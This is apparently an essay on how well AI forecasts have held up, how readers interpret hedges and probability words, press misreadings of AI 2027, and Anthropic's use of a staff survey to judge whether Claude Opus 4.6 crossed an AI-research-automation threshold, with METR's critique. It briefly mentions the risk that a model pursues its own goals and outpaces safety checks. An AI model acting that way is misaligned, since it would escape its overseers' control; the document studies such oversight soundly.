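The record is fullest for 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people estimated, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

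| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
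| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts beat an assumption of no change on the benchmarks but not on public concern, where "no change" would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points and the median forecast missed by 1.4. On revenue, the median beat "no change" but was still too low by almost half. Many respondents, including people who expected AI to transform the world, had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

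The benchmark forecasts look a little better than they were, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, more than half of the year's gain, and raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. Anyone who answered in January and assumed the SWE-bench score would stay there would have missed by 9 points, while the median forecast missed by 7. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote up the results overestimated progress on FrontierMath. After seeing o3, he expected scores to end the year clearly above 50%.

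Survey respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and the weapons question accounts for most of that score. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

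Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts of 2025 results on the AI research benchmarks as those who expected it later. The small difference could easily be chance, so these forecasts don't show which group to believe about 2030.

### Expert panels that guessed too low

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

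That forecast was too low, but the error isn't strong evidence that AI is several years ahead of the experts' expectations. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so the experts were off by about three problems. At the time of the question, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three.

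The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

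A result above the median isn't in itself a forecasting error, because a well-calibrated forecaster's medians should be too low half the time. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that both experts and superforecasters on its earlier panels had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's 2022 tournament produced the estimates of extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though only some of these concerned AI.

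People can also misread an answer to a well-defined question. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticized a question that asked the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. A forecast of how a panel will vote differs from the probability of an event. Every panelist could expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress" and still be sure that most of the panel won't. The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

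### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* makes far more checkable claims than most writing about AI. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a scenario in detail is valuable even if that particular version is unlikely. A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so the useful question is how far wrong it is.

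AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts real progress at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario. The project calculated this grade as follows:

1. For each prediction with a number, it estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story. A value of 1 means on pace, and 0.5 means half as fast.
2. It grouped the predictions into categories, such as computing power and revenue, and took an average for each.
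3. It combined the categories into one figure, which came out between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average.

OpenAI's valuation rose at roughly a third of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October, about six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

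The second step lowered the grade that the project gave its own scenario. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and the step was meant to keep them from counting for nearly half of the total. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%.

This choice has a large effect on dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding completely around the start of 2027, some 21 months after publication. At 84% of the pace, it would take 25 months and happen in about May 2027. At 58%, it would take 36 months and happen in about April 2028. (The project expected a later date still, mid-2028 even at 65%, because it thought that growth in computing power and research staff would slow.)

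Sometimes it isn't clear what the prediction was. METR's measurements of the 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's published graph, which contained the error titotal found. Readers who had relied on the graph would say AI had fallen well behind, while the modellers could say they had been right.

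In the uplift part of the grade, both the starting estimate and the end-of-year estimate rest on impressions. *AI 2027* came out before its authors had seen METR's first trial, and they later decided they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. By the end of the year, the AI Futures Project thought uplift had only reached about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. One of the authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was the main reason the uplift score was so low, at 17%. The score mostly reflects the revised starting estimate, so it is poor evidence of how fast uplift grew.

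In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Progress may have sped up since the earlier estimate of 65%, but the two figures are hard to compare because the project also changed its method. It dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including one that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 85% (the actual best was 74.5%). It also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

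In the new grading, the largest forecasting error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen as their measure showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have chosen another, because AI does seem to be on people's minds more than it was a year ago. They may be right, but people put forecasts in writing partly so that they can't later use an impression to excuse a miss.

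The authors also graded the parts of the story without numbers, and judged most of the 2025 ones to be on track. They conceded some clear misses. For instance, they had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the lead looked more like 0 to 2 months. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign of it. They graded some other predictions more generously. The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently", and the authors counted this as correct. One reader took the word to mean every day or week, and would have given the prediction a B or B-minus.

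A correct prediction also deserves less credit if everyone already expected it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* helps readers account for this by rating each prediction in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. That scenario is a large part of why people took *AI 2027* seriously. Some of the events it predicted came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that he thought AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022.

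### Too early, too late and too sure

People who forecast in public have made large errors in both directions. *2025 in AI predictions* collects claims about that year and finds that most overestimated AI, though bold claims are easier to notice and collect than cautious ones. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Aidan McLau gave 60% to one of OpenAI's models solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would build an AI as good as he was at proving theorems. None of this happened, although Musk's claim is too vague to judge clearly.

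Sceptics have missed as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a 2025 podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted 1 to 2 years. By July 2026 the institute claimed that AI had matched them on its benchmark. If so, even Cowen's estimate was slightly too long. But *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes part of the claim. The benchmark gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, and none of the systems had clearly beaten that price on those questions, so an AI could do well by mostly copying the market.

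Forecasts for distant dates can't be scored yet, but we can examine how they have been revised. Someone who expects to adopt an earlier date next year should adopt it now, so a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't drift predictably in one direction. According to a scorecard on the EA Forum, *Situational Awareness*, expert medians for AGI moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, and Metaculus gave 2033 in February 2026. The comparison is rough because the definitions and the people differ. Still, such a large shift suggests that the early estimates were too late or were updated too slowly as evidence came in. The AI Futures Project's dates, by contrast, moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026.

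Forecasters can get the direction right and still be too confident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming competition. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that the ranges for this question were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Respondents could have chosen a range of 0% to 100%, which was certain to be right. He saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

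Carlini could check the ranges without waiting for outcomes, because if no possible answer falls inside more than half of them, the forecasters can't be right 90% of the time.

The 2025 survey gives a less discouraging result. Its respondents could add ranges that they were 80% sure contained the true value. Across the seven questions, the ranges were right about 77% of the time on average, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. But fewer than half of the respondents gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones. They also forecast only one year ahead, while Carlini's readers forecast at least two.

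Ajeya Cotra's record shows how much judgement is involved even when a forecaster is careful. She came third in the 2025 survey, and looking back, she thought she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she named ten tasks that AI might do by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models.

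AI had clearly done two of the tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done two others. One was writing a paper good enough for a leading mathematics journal. AI had proved new results but might not be able to explain them well enough. It had clearly not organised a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

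Her probabilities imply a less dramatic reading. She gave five tasks an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which adds up to five expected successes by December. By mid-August, with about 60% of the forecasting period gone, she had two clear successes and two arguable ones, about what one would expect if progress were on schedule. She may have good reasons to think it is ahead, since AI succeeded at some of the tasks early and by a wide margin, but the "30% to 50%" is an impression she formed while looking at her forecasts.

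### Whether exact numbers help

People who avoid numbers often say that 26% conveys no more than "about a quarter" on a subject this uncertain. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this claim on 888,328 forecasts about world politics. They made each forecast coarser, as if the forecaster had chosen from a short list of phrases, and scored it again. The forecasts, made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015, covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

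Coarser forecasts might do worse because the Brier score adds an extra penalty of (*p* − *q*)² when a forecaster believes *q* but states *p*. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and we replace each with the middle of a band of width *w*, the average extra penalty is *w*²/12.

| How analysts express uncertainty | Bands | Average extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
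| "We judge that" | 2 | 0.021 |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 0.009 |
| A scale of seven phrases | 7 | 0.002 |
| Whole percentages | 101 | less than 0.00001 |

Friedman and colleagues found that coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, including with the seven phrases that US intelligence agencies recommend. The result didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short deadlines or the choice of scoring rule. The arithmetic alone couldn't show this, because real forecasters aren't perfectly calibrated. If they tend to be overconfident, moving their 97% to the middle of a band could improve their scores.

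Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found that economists who rounded their probabilities of a downturn tended to be less accurate, but noted that worse forecasters might round more. Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each person's forecasts with rounded versions of the same forecasts. However, their questions were about politics, and each had to be precise enough for a judge to settle. Nobody has shown that precision helps as much with a question like when AI will automate research.

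In the spring of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A footnote in his post on easy-to-verify software tasks, published by Redwood Research, gives the new figure as "perhaps 26%". Using that figure, his odds rose from about 0.18 to 0.35, so he was treating the new evidence as about twice as likely if full automation is coming by then as if it isn't. The evidence included several models that had exceeded his expectations, and AI agents that completed software projects he thought would take people months or years.

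He warned that his figure of 26% was unstable, and that he had moved towards later dates in the previous week just by thinking more. He still gave an exact figure because he thought he would forecast very slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%. He saw no conflict between being this exact and expecting to change his mind.

He is right that these are compatible, because an estimate can be precise without being resilient. If his best guess today is 26%, rounding it to 30% adds an expected penalty of 0.0016 by his own estimate and gains him nothing. That loss is tiny, and much smaller than the error of a reader who takes 26% to mean "between 25% and 27%". So the exact figure does no harm as long as the warning stays attached.

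In his update, he also admitted an error. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. He could point to the mistake because he had put the earlier figure in writing. The mistake helps to explain why his headline probability moved, but it doesn't show that 15% was wrong. The 20 is also his own tentative estimate, based partly on experiments with software he had written himself, so the evidence that his forecast failed is itself close to an impression.

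### The missing comparison

None of these records can show that forecasts are better than impressions, because no one has compared the two for the same people and the same events. The respondents to the 2025 survey predicted benchmark scores well, while the developers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their working speed. But these were different people answering different questions. If the two groups had swapped questions, the developers might have done well and the survey respondents badly.

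The questions also provide fewer independent results than their number suggests, because a single strong model can raise the scores on several benchmarks at once. If forecasters' errors on five benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average error is only as informative as it would be from about 1.7 independent questions (5/(1 + 4 × 0.5)). Having 421 respondents doesn't help with this, because they all face the same five results. Nearly all the results so far come from forecasts made three years ahead or less, while much of the argument about AI concerns the 2030s.

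Researchers could make a fairer comparison with the method proposed in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, which scores vague predictions using the probabilities that readers infer from them. They could ask people to describe in a paragraph where AI is heading, and only afterwards ask for numbers. Readers who haven't seen the numbers would then turn the paragraphs into probabilities, and the researchers could score both versions against the same outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects written reasons along with its panelists' forecasts, so it has some of the material.

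## What readers take from hedges, numbers and labels

Readers may take an author's words to mean a different probability from the one the author had in mind. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on climate reports, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words official meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%.

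Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that its uncertainty phrase was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could click to open the official table of meanings. The rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the official range or a narrower one.

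| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with a range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the numbers, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The wording of the sentences may partly explain this, since three of the six with these phrases also contained a "not", as in "very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue". But people also misread plainer sentences. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70% in a statement about past temperatures.

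If an author correctly judges a claim to be 95% likely but a reader takes the wording to mean 70%, the reader's expected Brier penalty rises by at least 0.06. Limiting the author to seven phrases adds only about 0.002 on average, so a misreading can do much more damage than a small vocabulary.

Printing the range in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The table that readers had to click to open helped only a little. Of the ranges given for the four phrases above by readers who could open it, 14% fell wholly within the official ones, compared with 6% for readers without the table. This is discouraging for authors who link the words "epistemic status" to an explanation and hope readers will follow the link.

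The same pattern appears outside Illinois. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a survey with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and numbers beside the words helped. Even with the numbers, only 40% of people gave answers matching the official definitions. Budescu told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that some respondents may have let their own opinion of the event affect their answer, although the researchers had asked them not to.

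A US survey by Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that people's readings of the IPCC's probability phrases, such as "likely", varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. The benefit of adding numbers to the phrases did not vary with either. Readers who think AI is overhyped may likewise take "likely" to mean a lower probability than enthusiasts do.

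Readers also have to guess which event the author means. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" higher probabilities in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, but Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event before giving its probability. Readers of "AI research will very likely speed up dramatically" have to guess both the probability and the event.

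Another remedy is to redefine the phrases to match ordinary use, in which "very likely" starts well below 90%. When researchers set the boundaries by how Americans use the four phrases, about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations fell within them, compared with 26% for the official boundaries.

### What a hedge does to trust

Some writers avoid hedges because they expect to lose credibility. Whether they do seems to depend on the form of the hedge. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that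 there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 without a hedge, 4.3 with the numerical range and 3.5 with the verbal hedge. The small drop with the range could have been chance. Trust in the report's writers was about 4.6 with no hedge or with the numerical range, but 4.2 with the verbal hedge. Across the four online experiments, the verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the numerical range lowered it by 0.15.

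An honest author should want readers to rely less on an uncertain figure, but people who read the vague sentence about unemployment may have imagined a larger error than the statisticians had in mind. They thought the figure much more uncertain than did people who saw the range, which was only about 5% either way.

Van der Bles and colleagues found that putting "an estimated" or "around" in front of a number had almost no effect on how uncertain readers thought it was.

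Halving or doubling the width of a range also made no clear difference to how uncertain readers thought the figure was, possibly because few people know whether 70,000 is a large error in unemployment statistics. The Illinois volunteers, however, gave narrower ranges when they saw narrower ones. Probabilities run from 0% to 100%, so anyone can see that a range of five points is narrow. A range of 1.3 to 2 for an engineer's speed-up may need an explanation.

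The last experiment used a real article on the BBC News website. Some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in it. These readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so a less sympathetic audience might react differently.

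In its *Paper Summary*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concluded for its own field that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". The experiments support this for facts such as unemployment, but they didn't test forecasts, and van der Bles and colleagues warn that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to handle.

In experiments by Price and Stone (2004), people tended to prefer a financial adviser who gave extreme probabilities over one whose moderate probabilities were better calibrated. They seemed to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Careful forecasters may therefore lose readers to reckless ones, though this doesn't always happen.

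*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguishes an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. So an author who writes "I put this at 60%" may lose less credibility than one who writes "I'm really not sure, but this seems more likely than not", even if both hold the same belief.

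People can also lose more faith in a speaker who was confident about a mistake, as Tenney and colleagues (2007) found with witnesses. Readers can only react this way to a commentator on AI if they find out about the mistake, which is difficult when the claim is undated.

### Whether a number makes a guess look better founded

If readers trust numbers more than vague words, authors can gain trust by inventing numbers. The journalist Ezra Klein criticized the rationalist and effective altruist communities for this on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He wondered whether a note such as "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of aggressive argument makes readers careful, or convinces them that such a self-critical author must be right. In his view, people often make up these percentages.

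The experiments on trust only partly support him. For official statistics, none of the hedges made readers trust a number more than they trusted the bare figure. But authors who are unsure usually have to choose between a number and a vague phrase, and readers trusted the figure with a range more than the figure with a vague sentence. British statisticians had calculated that range from data, whereas an author may pick 60% because it feels right, and readers may still give it some of the same trust.

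Budescu and colleagues suggest matching the precision of the message to the precision of the evidence. Authors could then write "likely (66%–85%)" about one claim and "likely (80%–90%)" about another, and the narrower range would show readers which claim has firmer support. An author who gives a single percentage can convey similar information by noting its resilience, meaning how little they expect further evidence to change it.

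### From a sentence to a header

No published experiment seems to have tested an epistemic status at the top of a blog post, and the existing results apply only partly. An IPCC phrase applies to a single sentence, which the volunteers could see when they answered. An epistemic status may cover fifty claims, and a reader may reach the important one twenty minutes later, when the status is no longer on the screen.

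Many headers also describe the evidence instead of giving a probability, as in "written in an hour, no figures checked". Van der Bles and colleagues call this indirect uncertainty and leave its effects to future research. However, regular readers of a forum know the convention, and may read a header more carefully than a member of the public would read an unfamiliar phrase.

A forum could test this easily. It could randomly assign readers to see the same post with a warning in the header, with that warning beside each main claim, or with no warning. A day later, it could ask them how likely the author thought each claim was, and have them describe the post to someone who hadn't read it. The descriptions matter because many people will only hear the claims second-hand. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles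 complained that uncertain estimates "get reported as absolutes".

### How newspapers read *AI 2027*

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for superintelligent AI, but many people took the title to mean that they confidently expected it that year. A mode can differ from a median, which is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

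The most likely year for an event (the mode) and the first year by which it has at least a 50% chance of having happened (the median) can be years apart when the event might come soon but could also be delayed for decades. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster gives the milestone a 75% chance of arriving after 2027.

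Writing a scenario can move the date even earlier if the author always chooses the most likely next step. Suppose AI must pass through three stages, and each independently has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. An author who picks the most likely length for each stage gets a total of three years. But the most likely total is four years, and the median is six, because a delay in any stage delays the end.

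The authors' medians were later than 2027 from the start. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists them for artificial general intelligence:

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | Median in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, so reporters were right that both men had pushed back their forecasts. But several newspapers compared the old mode with new medians or with results from the group's new model, which made the change look larger. Some also mistook the default forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings.

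The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from The Guardian, opens by saying that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Two Romanian outlets retold the Guardian article, and both contrasted 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. Readers would naturally conclude that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast back by seven years.

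Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* kept the qualifications that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that other members of Kokotajlo's team expected later dates. It also quoted his remark that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. But its headline means "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon", which none of them had claimed.

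HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) changed the "most likely" estimate to "only one of the probabilities", a much weaker claim. It quoted Kokotajlo saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, but left out his next sentence, about the longer timelines. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* mentioned the uncertainty but called 2027 a "central estimate", which many readers would take to mean the median.

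The authors accept part of the blame. They put the earlier year in the title and their later medians in a footnote, and they concede that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. Even so, Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that they had tried to write what was most likely, but that one could debate "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

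### An 18% gain and a 1.6-fold speed-up

Bowley criticised posts that dropped the qualifications from METR's inconclusive 2026 follow-up and presented it as showing an 18% productivity boost. He didn't name the posts, so it is hard to tell how far the claim spread.

The posts left out both the wide margin of error and METR's view that the true gain was probably larger. Restoring only the margin of error would make AI look less useful than METR believed, while restoring only METR's view would make the evidence look too strong. The number's meaning also changed, because developers who take 18% less time get 22% more done per hour (1/0.82 = 1.22).

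Bowley's correction had a similar problem. He wrote that developers had become so reliant on AI that they wouldn't work without it, even in a control group, but 57 developers did take part.

Greenblatt's guess that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic had become 1.6 times as fast lost its label in a different way. An automated summary of Redwood Research's post, on a site called Briefly, states the guess as fact: "The engineering speed-up has reached approximately 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic." The last line says that the post mixes speculative and grounded claims, but readers can't tell which kind this is.

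The software isn't the only cause. Greenblatt's own sentence has "more like 1.6x" and no "I guess", because he had put his main warning at the top of the post. A person or program that copies only that sentence omits the warning. The copy keeps "more like", but this is close to "around", which made no difference to readers in the experiments on trust.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized, to see how often the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals. For example, a summary might make a claim about patients in general when the researchers had reported only on the patients in their trial.

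Most of the models overgeneralised even when the instructions asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

Developers have since replaced these models, and the newest ones may do better. The study measured whether a summary kept the limits on whom or what a finding applies to, whereas Greenblatt's missing label concerned how sure he was. A model could keep "at OpenAI and Anthropic", as the one behind Briefly's summary did, and still omit that 1.6 was a guess.

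## Staff impressions as evidence in safety decisions

Most impressions of AI progress affect only what people believe, but in February 2026 Anthropic used the impressions of 16 employees to help decide which safety requirements applied to a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, then included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crossed this threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic worried that such a model might speed up AI research until the company's safety checks could no longer keep up. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to meet a certain security standard and publish a case explaining how it had addressed the risk that the model would pursue its own goals.

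Anthropic had built automated research tasks to show that its models were below the threshold. A model that fails tasks an entry-level researcher could do can't replace that researcher, but a model that passes may still be unable to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model, shows that the model could do nearly all of these tasks. On one that involved speeding up low-level code, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. On a set of scaled-down research projects, the model scored 0.612, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold.

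Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. It had run such surveys before, including one described in the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The earlier surveys covered only heavy users, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

### From five to zero

Anthropic asked the 16 whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

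Several of the last five had given other answers that didn't fit. Some thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it hardly made them more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could become such a replacement.

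One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from Anthropic while reviewing the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that relied on the survey. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but a missing answer is still not a "no". Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one didn't answer. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, and also wrote an updated review that assumed Anthropic would correct it.

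Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would mean a model had crossed the threshold. It "broadly" expected such a model to get many, from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 could count as many or few, which made it easier to treat those five answers as mistakes to clear up than as a finding.

The staff's other comments were more informative than the count. They said the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases, but with some guidance it sometimes finished a week's work in under a day. They estimated it made them between 1.3 and 8 times as productive, with a median of 2. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. The company called the case for this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model".

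### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists five problems with the survey. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty without changing the report's main conclusion.

| Problem | Severity | What METR recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant | An option such as "<1%", or any percentage |
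| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Other evidence, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency or research spending |
| Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied higher risk | Minor | No specific change |
| The title and wording revealed the purpose | Minor | Neutral wording |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | More people, with details of their access to the model |

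The first problem would have remained even if every respondent had been honest and well informed. Anthropic would have received the same answers whether all 16 privately put the chance that the model could soon replace researchers at 2% or at 45%. It was using the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and a 45% chance would not support that.

METR doubted staff judgement because developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. It was especially sceptical that people could predict what a model they had barely used might do with better scaffolding.

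Following up only some of the answers can bias the result even if nobody feels pressure to change their mind. Suppose that 4 of the 16 believe the model qualifies, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One of the 4 says "no" and 3 of the other 12 say "yes", so 6 people say "yes" in total. If the company talks only to those 6, it finds the 3 mistaken "yes" answers but misses the mistaken "no", and ends up with 3 instead of the 4 it would get by talking to everyone. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations, and had no reason to think that the company had pressed people hard.

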